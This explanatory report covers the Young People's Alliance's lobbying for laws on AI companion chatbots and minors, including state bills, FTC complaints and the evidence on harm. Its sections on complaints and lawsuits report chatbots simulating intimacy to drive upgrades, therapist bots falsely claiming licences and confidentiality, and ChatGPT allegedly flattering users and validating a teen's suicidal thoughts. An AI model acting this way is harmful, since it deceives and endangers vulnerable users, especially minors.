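# The Young People's Alliance and its lobbying for laws on AI companion chatbots and minors

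## What is the Young People's Alliance, and how did it come to lobby on chatbots?

The Young People's Alliance is an American advocacy group, founded in North Carolina and run by students and young adults. It campaigns for laws restricting AI chatbots that act as friends, partners or confidants to minors. These are usually called companion chatbots, and the best known are Replika and Character.AI. The group's first bill, in 2023, was about social media and would have stopped platforms from using young people's data to decide what to show them. When companion chatbots became popular, the group applied much of the same argument to them.

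### Founders, members and money

Sam Hiner, now the executive director, and his childhood friend Mick Tobin founded the group in May 2020, according to UNC-Chapel Hill's *Sam Hiner ’25 advocates for young people* (2026). Hiner was then in high school in Mooresville, North Carolina. InfluenceWatch's *Young People’s Alliance*, a critical profile by a watchdog site, gives the founding year as 2022, and the group's tax filings give 2021. The dates probably mark different stages of the group's development, since the two teenagers could email politicians without a legal entity, and the charitable arm received its tax exemption only in July 2022. The pandemic made early lobbying easy because reaching a legislator took only a Zoom link, according to Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights' *Sam Hiner*. The group's first causes included ending child marriage and protecting teenage drivers.

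Chapters followed at the University of North Carolina and Duke, where the two founders went to college. InfluenceWatch counted nine chapters in October 2023. By January 2026, a UNC-Chapel Hill alumni profile reported 65 chapters, 1,800 members, five full-time employees and more than 70 part-time workers. Hiner had moved to Washington by then. The profile is a friendly source, and its figures presumably came from Hiner. Even at face value, they average about 28 members a chapter.

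The Young People's Alliance is legally two organisations. One is a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that may lobby without a fixed limit, and the other is an Education Fund, a 501(c)(3) charity whose lobbying is restricted by law. In 2024 the 501(c)(4) took in $278,252 and spent $144,679, while the Education Fund took in $456,823 and spent $238,498, according to tax filings republished by the data site Siviq. Together they spent roughly $158,000 on technology policy and much of the rest on registering and mobilising student voters. Gifts and grants to the Education Fund rose from $7,500 in 2022 to $79,000 in 2023 and about $445,000 in 2024.

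Ava Smithing, the advocacy director, was the best-paid officer in 2024. She earned $65,306, while Hiner earned $32,043 from the two bodies together. In early 2025 she was speaking for the group on chatbots, and Context's *Chatbots pose challenge to guarding child mental health* gives her title as advocacy and operations director. She has since made a podcast with the Toronto Star about growing up online, which starts from her own story of a social media spiral at age 12 that nearly killed her.

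The Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund appears repeatedly in the records as a donor. It pools money from more than a dozen funders, including the Archewell Foundation of Prince Harry and Meghan Markle. Hopelab, a participant in the fund, announced that the first round, in 2023, gave $2 million to 26 organisations. InfluenceWatch puts the individual grants at between $25,000 and $200,000 but could not establish the group's share. The donor later renewed its support for the Education Fund and named the group again in a third round worth $1.9 million, this time for work on what it called AI's "encroachments on our humanity".

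The Young People's Alliance describes itself on its links page as a "bipartisan youth-led movement". AFA Action, the lobbying affiliate of the conservative American Family Association, asked in the headline of a 2025 opinion article, *The Young People's Alliance*, whether the group was organic activism or a "Wealthy Progressive Tool". InfluenceWatch traces the founders' activism to opposition to Republican measures in the state legislature. The group's donors and early partners lend some support to that suspicion. Its legislative record fits its own description better, because a Republican lawmaker took up its first bill and the federal chatbot bill it later endorsed has sponsors from both parties.

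### House Bill 644

Hiner was in his second year at university when the group drafted North Carolina's House Bill 644, the Social Media Algorithmic Control in Information Technology Act. The local news site Chapelboro reported in April 2023 that he emailed several legislators before Representative Jeff McNeely agreed to help, and that support then grew quickly. The bill targeted curated feeds. Platforms build a profile of each user from what that person watches and shares, then use it to choose which posts and advertisements to show next. Hiner argued that this process produced echo chambers, contributed to body-image problems and kept people scrolling. Without the profiles, he said, users would mostly see posts from friends and generally popular posts.

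*House Bill 644*, a legislative staff analysis (McCraw, 2023), describes how the bill would have done this. The bill covered platforms with more than a million monthly users in the United States. They could use a North Carolinian's data in recommendations only with consent, and had to offer the full service even to people who refused. Even with consent, a platform that knew or had reason to know that a user was a minor could not use the minor's data to select content or advertising. Platforms would have asked users their age and accepted the answer, with no liability if a minor lied. This method would have intruded little on users' privacy, but a 14-year-old could easily have got around it. The attorney general could sue over violations, and individuals could sue if a violation had harmed them. The bill also set up a 21-member task force on data privacy and reserved one seat, by name, for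 the North Carolina Young People's Alliance.

The industry objected at once. CCIA (2023), a trade association of communications and technology firms, wrote to the committee that automated decision-making was complex and the state should study it further before acting. Hiner recalls in the Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights profile that companies told legislators any regulation would "break the algorithms".

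House Bill 644 had 62 sponsors, more than half the chamber, but Open States' *HB 644* (2023) records no floor vote. McNeely and his colleagues filed the bill on 17 April 2023, and a judiciary committee approved a revised version on 25 April and sent it to the Appropriations Committee. Neither Open States nor the bill history in UNC School of Government's *Social Media Algorithmic Control in IT Act* (2023) lists any later action.

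McNeely tried again two years later with House Bill 860, which kept the ban on using minors' data and added default settings, such as having autoplay and notifications switched off. It passed a House committee unanimously on 17 June 2025, according to Carolina Journal's *NC advances youth privacy bill targeting social media*. The bill also kept the task-force seat, as North Carolina General Assembly's *House Bill 860* shows. It then went to Appropriations, as the earlier bill had, and UNC School of Government's *Social Media Control in IT Act* (2025) lists no action after that day. Both bills had wide support but stalled in Appropriations, which is a reason for caution in measuring success by the number of sponsors or introductions.

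### From feeds to companions

By 2024 the Education Fund was running a research programme on "manipulative social media algorithms and AI companions", according to its tax filing. The public campaign on chatbots was under way by January 2025, when *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) quoted Hiner saying that companion bots existed "to manipulate people into spending more time online". This applied the 2023 argument about feeds to companion bots.

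A rule against using personal data was harder to apply to AI companions than to social media. A feed still works without a profile of the user, but a chatbot that remembers nothing about the person it talks to is hardly a companion, so the rule would come close to a ban. Hiner said of social media in 2023, "We're not trying to get rid of it", but in April 2026 he praised a bill that would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors.

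In this report, a companion chatbot is an AI system that talks in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship with a user over many sessions. The standard example is Replika, launched in 2017. Users pick a friend, girlfriend or boyfriend, and the bot supplies an invented family history, a "diary" and professed feelings. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built for many tasks, though some people also use them for comfort. Chow noted that most major chatbots remind users they are not human and cannot feel, while Replika's bots often present the connection as genuine.

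Campaigners object to chatbots' human-like features, meaning any behaviour that might convince users that the software is human or conscious, or that it has feelings and wants of its own. They also object to emotional dependence, which is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company to a degree that harms the user or displaces human relationships. Robbie Torney told senators on behalf of the advocacy group Common Sense Media that platforms "profit from their emotional dependency" (*Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025).

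It is hard to write the distinction between companion and general-purpose chatbots into law because it depends partly on how a product is sold and partly on how a person uses it. A law that covers only chatbots marketed as companions would leave out ChatGPT, yet Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) points out that even more young people use general-purpose chatbots than companions, and that general-purpose chatbots can behave in the same way. If the law instead covers any chatbot that behaves warmly, it may also apply to a language tutor. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) made this complaint about the federal GUARD Act, whose definition it read as wide enough to cover any bot with a friendly tone. *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, says companion bans often regulate general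 chatbots too.

The children's advocacy group Fairplay thought the GUARD Act's definition needed strengthening to cover the wide array of chatbots causing harm, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. The same definition was also criticized as too broad. Fairplay would prefer a law that prohibits harmful design features in any product. Such a law would avoid having to classify chatbots, but someone would still have to decide when a pleasant manner becomes a claim to have feelings. That decision matters commercially, and technology companies have been trying to get state safety rules written so that some of their key products are exempt, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026).

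### The legal terms

Four legal terms recur in the bills.

A duty of loyalty obliges a company to act in its users' best interests when they conflict with its own. Lawyers owe their clients a similar duty. It requires more than a duty of care, which obliges a company to take reasonable steps against harm. A bot that pleads with a lonely user not to log off might breach a duty of loyalty even if nobody could prove an injury. The group was already making a similar argument in January 2025, when Chow reported that a law on companion bots could impose a fiduciary relationship, the legal term for such an obligation.

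House Bill 644 contained a limited private right of action, a provision that lets an injured person sue under a law instead of leaving enforcement to the government. Companies tend to fear this provision more than most because an attorney general is constrained by a budget and other priorities, while a bereaved family's lawyer may not be.

Age verification means checking a user's age with evidence such as an identity document, rather than just asking. House Bill 644 relied only on asking. A ban on companion chatbots for minors needs age verification to work, which means adults must also prove that they are not children. ITIF lists this burden on adults among its main objections to the bans.

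Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states in 2026. An act of Congress could either set a common minimum standard or override stricter state rules. On its link page, the group asks supporters to call their representatives and oppose an "AI moratorium", a proposed freeze on state regulation.

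### How the group lobbies

The chatbot campaign's first documented public act was a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, on 28 January 2025. In it, the Young People's Alliance, the youth organisation Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project accused Replika of deceptive marketing and manipulative design. Context reported that around the same time the Alliance was pressing the Food and Drug Administration to treat chatbots that offer therapy as Class II medical devices, which would subject them to safety and effectiveness standards.

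It also signs coalition statements. Smithing signed the National Declaration on AI and Kids' Safety of 12 May 2025, which called for bans on manipulative design and for independent safety audits. The group also has its own coalition, the Human-Like Artificial Intelligence Coalition, and has published a policy framework on human-like AI.

The group appears to tailor its opinion articles somewhat to their readers. Sparkle Rainey, its communications director, wrote *California fails to protect families from AI exploitation* (2025) for a section of the Washington Examiner devoted to conservative values. In the article, published on 17 October, she warns that machine companionship undermines marriage and family, and attacks California's Democratic governor for vetoing a stricter chatbot bill. Eleven days later, AFA Action published its article on whether the group was a progressive front.

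The group's oldest method is working with state legislators, which its founders began doing by email and Zoom during the pandemic. The best-documented example is House Bill 644, filed in April 2023. On chatbots, UNC-Chapel Hill credits the coalition with recently prompting bills in several states, and the group's link page advertises an "advocacy win" in Virginia.

Smithing testified before a House subcommittee on 17 April 2024, and Tiber Creek Group's *Legislative Solutions to Protect Kids Online and Ensure Americans’ Data Privacy Rights* (2024) lists her as a witness. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Witness Spotlight* introduced her as someone confronting social media companies' exploitation of mental health. The hearing concerned social media and data privacy, not chatbots. In its tax filing for that year, the Alliance claims as a success the inclusion of provisions on algorithms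 in the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate passed the act in July 2024, but the House never voted on it.

### Timeline, January 2025 to September 2026

- 28 January 2025: complaint against Replika to the Federal Trade Commission.
- Spring 2025: North Carolina senators introduce S 624, a chatbot bill that the group publicly supports. McNeely files House Bill 860 on social media on 9 April.
- 12 May 2025: National Declaration on AI and Kids' Safety.
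- October 2025: California enacts SB 243 on companion chatbots, and the governor vetoes the stricter AB 1064. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduce the GUARD Act.
- November 2025: joint recommendations for changes to the GUARD Act.
- 30 April 2026: Representatives Valerie Foushee and Blake Moore introduce the House version, with Hiner's endorsement in Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026).
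- 1 July 2026: an Assembly committee hears a follow-up to SB 243 that the California Senate had passed 39–0, the subject of California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).
- 18 September 2026: NPR reports on Google's part in drafting state chatbot laws.

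## What does the group say companion chatbots do to young people, and does the evidence bear it out?

The group argues that companion chatbots harm young people in a series of steps. Companies profit when users keep coming back, so they design bots to hold attention, and simulated intimacy does this well. Users become attached and give the bot time and trust that would otherwise go to other people. A teenager who was already struggling may end up confiding mainly in software. The evidence is fairly good for the early steps and weaker for the later ones. Bots do simulate intimacy, and some users do become attached. It is much less clear that chatbots displace friends, and the claim about suicide rests on individual deaths whose causes are still in dispute.

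### The argument in the group's own words

Hiner told Chow in January 2025 that companion bots were "love-bombing" users, by which he meant sending them very intimate messages early on to get them hooked. Smithing told Context that Replika used "AI-generated intimacy to make users emotionally dependent for profit". Hiner later described AI companions as a "crutch" in Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions*. He said they can entertain children and fill a gap left by loneliness for a while, but weaken children's ability to connect with other people.

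Rainey argues in the Washington Examiner that this weakening happens because children learn social norms from peers, who sometimes disagree with them, while a companion chatbot affirms them and never corrects them. As a result, she says, they come to expect "intimacy without sacrifice". She compares the comfort to junk food, which fills hunger without nourishing, and calls dependence the industry's business model.

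The business-model claim needs some adjustment, because Hiner's criticism about time spent online fits social media better, where more time means more advertising revenue. Replika sells subscriptions, and an extra hour of conversation adds to its maker's computing costs. A subscription company needs users to renew and upgrade. Attachment helps with that too, so the incentive is real, but sales techniques are as important to examine as hours of use. The group addressed those techniques in its complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

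### The complaints to regulators

The group and its co-filers, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed the January 2025 complaint against Luka, Inc., which owns Replika. According to Encode's announcement, they relied on the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices.

Much of the complaint concerns advertising. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint*, Luka aimed its ads at vulnerable people and promised therapeutic and emotional benefits without clinical validation. Some ads offered relief from loneliness or relationship trouble, and others promised results in language learning and financial coaching. The three groups accused Luka of misstating scientific research and of publishing testimonials from invented users, with real people's social media handles attached to make them look genuine. They said several ads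 addressed teenagers directly.

The groups' remaining allegations concern Replika's design. They alleged that its bots send users a blurred "romantic" image that, when tapped, opens a prompt to buy the premium version, and that bots also bring up the upgrade at emotionally or sexually charged points in a conversation. They also argued that Luka makes its bots as human-like as possible and so deceives users into unhealthy attachments, a particular risk for young and neurodivergent people. Luka officially restricts Replika to adults. Hiner said that many teenagers get past the age check, but Chow reports no figure from him.

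The advertising allegations are easier to prove, because an investigator can compare an advertisement with the study it cites or look for the person in a testimonial. The design allegations require the commission to treat emotional dependence as a consumer injury, and its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already shown little willingness to do so. In a 2024 dissent about targeted advertising, he wrote that regulators "should avoid creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses".

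The groups asked for an investigation. Replika did not answer requests for comment from Chow or Context. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had responded to earlier criticism in October 2024 by saying that a company cannot account for everything people say in a chat, and that the technology had improved a lot.

On 10 June 2025 the Young People's Alliance joined a second complaint, Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), about user-made "therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. The 22 signatories sent it to the FTC and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state. The complainants tested the bots. Character.AI's most popular therapist character, with more than 46 million interactions, claimed two professional credentials and told the tester that their chats were confidential,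 though Character.AI's privacy policy let the company use them for many purposes. The complainants also built a "trauma therapist" whose description said it had no licence, but it still gave a tester a North Carolina licence number.

This is better evidence than most of what campaigners offer because anyone with an account could have repeated the test. It is evidence of deception, but it does not show how many users believed the bots or what happened to those who did.

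In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into how seven AI companies' chatbots affect young people. Tech Justice Law Project (2025) welcomed the inquiry. The seven included Character.AI and Meta, the targets of the June complaint, but not Luka. The commission does not appear to have acted publicly on the Replika complaint.

### Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after long and intimate conversations with bots on Character.AI, one of them modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that the platform was responsible for his death and sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, and Google, which the two men had just rejoined in a $2.7 billion deal, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

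Character.AI called the death a "tragic situation" and promised more safety features for underage users. In court it argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots produce. In May 2025 a federal judge let the case go ahead and declined, at that point, to treat the output as protected speech. She did not rule on whether the chatbot caused any harm, because a judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and asks only whether they could support a claim. The Consumer Federation of America overstated the ruling by reading it as affirming that the chatbot is a product under liability law and that its output has no First Amendment protection.

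Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle five lawsuits, including Garcia's, and Google settled with it, so no court will now decide the question in her case. A settlement is not an admission, and companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones. According to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), by the time it settled Character.AI had added pop-ups pointing to mental health resources and stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its bots, leaving them only one-time stories and videos.

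In October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets it keep operating while it looks for a buyer. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Litigation was clearly part of the trouble, but the company had also struggled to bring in revenue and had to compete with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, so its bankruptcy is poor evidence either way about how its chatbots affected teenagers.

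### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had been using ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that he first used the chatbot for schoolwork and later confided in it, and that over several months its replies validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death.

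OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing, it argued that Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. OpenAI had conceded in August that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This matters for the group's argument because people who depend on a chatbot are the most likely to have long conversations with it.

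At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 suits against OpenAI, including Raine's, to be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination puts the shared evidence and legal questions before one court. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* explains that the suits arise from GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In August the court approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the proceeding had grown to 33 suits by 1 December. The newest concerned a 15-year-old boy whose father blames ChatGPT's "dark philosophical discussions". The families were still finding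 out whether the law can hold the developer responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

State governments have since made a similar argument about dependence. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. But the states also cite the models' sycophancy (their tendency to flatter and agree with users) and their mimicry of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users and build dependency. These are allegations too, and the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they should not count as eight independent assessments.

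Rainey wrote about the deaths of Raine and Setzer as though their cause were settled, but it is not. Chat logs record what the chatbot wrote and when, which is more direct evidence than researchers usually have in studies of television or social media. But the logs cannot show whether the teenager would still have died without the chatbot. Lawsuits also cannot show how often such deaths occur, because nobody sues over harmless or helpful conversations. Context noted in early 2025 that there was little evidence that chatbots generally encourage violence or self-harm.

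### How many teenagers use them, and for what

The survey campaigners cite most is Common Sense Media's 2025 poll of 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17. It found that 72% had tried an AI companion, and Knox (2025) reports that 52% used one regularly, at least a few times a month. About a third of the teenagers had used companions for social interaction or relationships, including role-play, romance, emotional support and conversation practice, according to The Christian Post's *72 percent of teens are using AI companions as advocates raise concern*. Around a third of users found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends.

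The reasons users gave are less alarming. Issues in Science and Technology (2025) reports that 18% used companions for advice, 17% valued their constant availability, 14% liked not being judged and 7% practised social skills. Entertainment and curiosity were more common reasons than any of these. 80% of users told Common Sense Media that they spent more time with real friends than with AI companions. That finding weakens the claim that companions displace friendship, at least for the typical teenager.

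Common Sense Media responds in its survey report that with so many users, "even a small percentage experiencing harm" means many vulnerable young people. The arithmetic is right, but the survey did not measure that percentage. Teenagers answered questions about themselves only once, so the survey can describe their chatbot use but cannot show its effects. Common Sense Media also campaigns for restrictions, though the 80% figure suggests that it did not hide results that weaken its case.

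Newer surveys show more young people using general-purpose chatbots for personal matters. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 64% of American teenagers used chatbots. Nearly one in five young people in the United States, or about 8 million, now ask chatbots for mental health advice, according to a study cited in Tech Policy Press' *Teens are relying on AI for emotional support*. The article also quotes a young man who had asked ChatGPT about his health symptoms and said he would once have asked his mother. If that is common, surveys that compare chatbots only with friends may miss cases in which a chatbot replaces a parent or a doctor.

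### Attachment and loneliness

The evidence for "love-bombing" comes largely from research on Replika. Chow cites a 2023 study in which researchers found that the bots tried to speed up relationships, for instance by giving virtual presents and starting conversations about confessing love. Users became attached in as little as two weeks. This closely matches Hiner's description, but the software was much cruder in 2023 than it is now. Replika is also officially closed to minors, so research on it is limited evidence about 14-year-olds. Chow also mentions research in which users became "deeply connected or addicted" to their bots, and other work linking use to social anxiety offline. In one study, users reported bots that encouraged suicide, eating disorders or violence.

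The most careful work on loneliness is a two-part study that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released in March 2025. In one part, researchers used automated tools to analyse nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions without reading them, and surveyed about 4,000 users. Emotional use was rare overall and concentrated in a small group of heavy users. In the other part, a four-week randomised trial, 981 adults exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

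People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with others. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* rightly described this as a correlation. The trial randomised the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, so lonelier people may simply have talked more. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

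The results that test causation were mixed. Voice seemed at first to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to produce less emotional dependence than open-ended conversation. If the group's argument were right, intimate conversation should raise both. The trial therefore gives some support to worry about heavy use, but rather little to the idea that intimacy by itself creates dependence. It also studied only adults, and they used a general-purpose assistant rather than a bot that professes love.

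Evidence on minors was still more limited in 2026. In *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) draws on developmental science and consultations to argue that designers should treat human-like behaviour as something they can turn down to reduce risk. This fits the group's focus on human-like features. The paper synthesises existing knowledge and makes recommendations, but it does not include a new test of whether those features harm adolescents.

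### Relief, and whether it lasts

In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open* by McBain, Bozick, Diliberti and colleagues, more than 90% of young Americans who had asked AI for mental health advice said it was somewhat or very helpful. Nearly two-thirds asked at least monthly. Advice that feels helpful can still be bad, and frequent use may be a sign of dependence or just of usefulness. Still, a ban would take away a source of advice that most of these people say helps them, and some of them have nobody else to ask.

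The American Institute for Boys and Men's *Synthetic companions, real risks* reviews evidence that AI companions reduce self-reported loneliness, most strongly when people use them briefly and for a structured purpose. It calls them "digital painkillers": they can relieve distress, but the people who most need relief are also at greatest risk of dependence and may never learn the coping skills that the relief replaces.

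The Young People's Alliance makes nearly the same reply. In their comparisons to a "crutch" and to junk food, Hiner and Rainey both concede that the comfort is real but deny that it lasts. This is plausible, and a stronger position than claiming that chatbots help nobody. But it is a prediction about how teenagers develop over years, and a four-week study of adults talking to ChatGPT cannot confirm it. Researchers would have to follow teenagers for much longer, measure their loneliness before they began using companions, and compare them with similar teenagers who did not use them.

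## What happened to the state bills in North Carolina, California and Virginia?

Of these three states, only California has enacted laws on companion chatbots, and the committee lists of those laws' supporters do not include the Young People's Alliance. The bill closest to the group's own thinking stalled in North Carolina. The group reports a win in Virginia, but the legislature there passed no chatbot bill in 2026.

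### North Carolina: S 624

Jim Burgin, a Republican state senator, filed S 624 on 25 March 2025, two months after the group's complaint against Replika. In Pluribus News' *Lawmakers address risks of companion chatbots*, Hiner said he hoped the bill would be "a first step" and warned that without such regulation children would become "isolated and addicted to these bots". Nothing shows that the group helped write the bill, but its two parts, medical-style oversight of therapy chatbots and a duty of loyalty, match demands the group was making at the time.

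The first part of the North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots* (2025) would have required a licence from the state Department of Justice to operate a chatbot that "deals substantially with health information". A licensed company would have had to prove in peer-reviewed controlled trials that its chatbot worked, compare it with human experts, carry liability insurance and pay for an outside audit every year. The bill did not define "substantially", so it is unclear whether ChatGPT, which many people ask about their symptoms, would have needed a licence.

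This part also had drafting problems. Inspectors could enter any "factory, warehouse, or establishment" where chatbots were manufactured, wording that doesn't suit software. The $50,000 penalty applied to violations of the section on inspections, as UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)* (2025) also notes, and not to the section that outlawed unlicensed chatbots. Read literally, the bill exposed a company to the fine for failing to keep records but not for operating without a licence.

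The second part covered chatbots more generally and protected users of every age. It applied to companies with more than $100,000 in annual revenue or more than 5,000 monthly American users, and barred them from designing chatbots in ways that "significantly conflict" with users' best interests. If a chatbot was designed for social connection, extended human-like conversation or emotional support, the company also had to run "reasonably effective systems to detect and prevent emotional dependence" and put the user's well-being ahead of engagement. At the start of every session, users would have to click to confirm they understood the bot was not human and could not feel emotions "such as love or lust". An injured user could sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater.

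ITIF objected that the duty of loyalty was vague and had no case law to define it. Its *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* predicted that companies would overcorrect to avoid liability and make companions harder for minors, or everyone, to use. The bill's text supports the complaint about vagueness. It did not define emotional dependence, and it defined best interests only as those affected when a user entrusts a platform with "data, labor, or attention", which would not help an engineer decide whether a particular feature was legal. Courts could have worked out the meaning over time, as they have with lawyers' duties, but companies would have faced lawsuits in the meantime. Overcorrection is a weaker objection for people who would rather minors had no AI companions at all, as Hiner did a year later.

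The bill's privacy rules made the duty harder to carry out. Companies had to remove anything linking a conversation to a particular user before storing or analysing it. But dependence shows up as a pattern in one person's conversations over weeks, and a company could hardly detect it without knowing which user each conversation came from.

S 624 stalled in committee. Burgin filed nearly the same text again as S 963, which the Senate referred to its rules committee on 4 May 2026 and which does not appear to have moved since. North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots* (2026) moved the effective date to January 2027 and set aside $50,000 to publicise the licensing rules. It also told the Department of Justice to write rules for both parts of the bill, whereas S 624 had provided for rules only on licensing. That partly answers ITIF's objection, because the department could then spell out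 what the duty of loyalty required. The penalty still did not apply to unlicensed chatbots. Hiner's statement of support was for the 2025 bill.

### California: how SB 243 changed

California's SB 243 originally targeted reward systems and required clear disclosures, an approach ITIF considered more reasonable. Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator, wrote the bill and presented it with Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, on 8 April 2025, the day of its first hearing. It covered any AI system that could meet a user's "social needs" and sustain a relationship over several interactions, so it applied to general-purpose chatbots as well as Replika.

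The table compares the text described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) with the enacted law, as summarised in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

| Subject | Text of 28 March 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and engagement | Reasonable steps to stop the bot giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use | No rule |
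| Notice that the bot is AI | For every user, at the start of each interaction and every three hours | For users whom the bot could reasonably mislead; always for known minors, with a reminder every three hours to take a break |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol that includes referral to crisis services | A similar protocol, which must also aim to stop the bot producing such content |
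| Sexual content | No rule | Reasonable measures to stop the bot showing known minors explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct |
| Reports on suicidal users | Annual | Annual, from July 2027 |
| Outside audits | Regular | None |
| Warning that companions may not suit some minors | Required | Required |
| Lawsuits by injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The same |
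| Exemptions | Customer service bots | Also workplace tools, video game characters and standalone voice devices |

The rule on rewards was the part of the bill closest to the group's argument about design. Unpredictable rewards keep people checking for the next one. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics told the committee that other digital products had long used such rewards to increase engagement, often harming mental health.

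The same rule drew the sharpest free-speech objection from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. It argued that courts would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means available. It doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify restricting all users, especially adults. It also thought the required suicide protocol was too vague for companies to know how to comply.

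Padilla's answer, according to Pluribus News, was "I don't see the First Amendment issue, personally." Assembly staff gave a fuller answer in their 2026 analysis of a later bill. They argued that when a language model generates text that no person chose, restricting it may not restrict any person's expression. They drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as an AI system acts more independently. This is a reasonable reply to companies, but it does less to address the concern about adults who want to read what the bot writes. The staff themselves quoted law professor Cass Sunstein's warning that restrictions on AI speech might violate people's rights.

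Industry groups led by TechNet objected mainly to the California bill's definition of a companion chatbot. They asked whether a chatbot running a mock job interview was meeting a "social need", and argued that general-purpose chatbots were much less likely to deceive anyone. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) replied that social needs meant the belonging people find with friends, family and partners, and that attachment was as much a risk as deception. It cited a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT. TechNet also feared lawsuits over trivial faults, such as a glitch that delayed a three-hour notice, although the bill allowed only people who had suffered an injury to sue.

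TechNet's last objection was that notices for minors would force companies to verify ages. In July the staff could reply that the notices went to everyone. That reply no longer held after amendments on 4 September made several protections depend on whether the operator knew a user was a minor. The change removed the need for age checks, but it also gave companies a reason to avoid learning which users were minors.

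Tech Oversight California withdrew its support for the bill three days later. Its executive director objected in *SB 243* (Haworth, 2025) to the knowledge requirement, the new exemptions, the delay in reporting and the loss of outside audits, and called the result "little more than value signaling". TechNet later confirmed part of this account when it told legislators that they had removed the audits after "industry engagement". The rule on rewards was still in the bill in July but was also removed before enactment.

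The Assembly passed the bill 59–1 on 10 September and the Senate passed it 33–3 the next day, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October. Garcia said a companion chatbot would no longer be able to speak to a child about suicide, but the law only requires a protocol, which doesn't guarantee that result. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, which had backed the bill in April, called it "basically a Nothing Burger" in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*.

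The Young People's Alliance was not listed as a supporter or opponent of SB 243 in April or July 2025. Its clearest statement came four days after the signing, when Rainey wrote in the Washington Examiner that the law, which she misnumbered AB 243, lacked the "substantive protections and accountability measures" of AB 1064. The group therefore considered the enacted law inadequate, but its view of the stronger spring version is unknown.

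### AB 1064 and the veto

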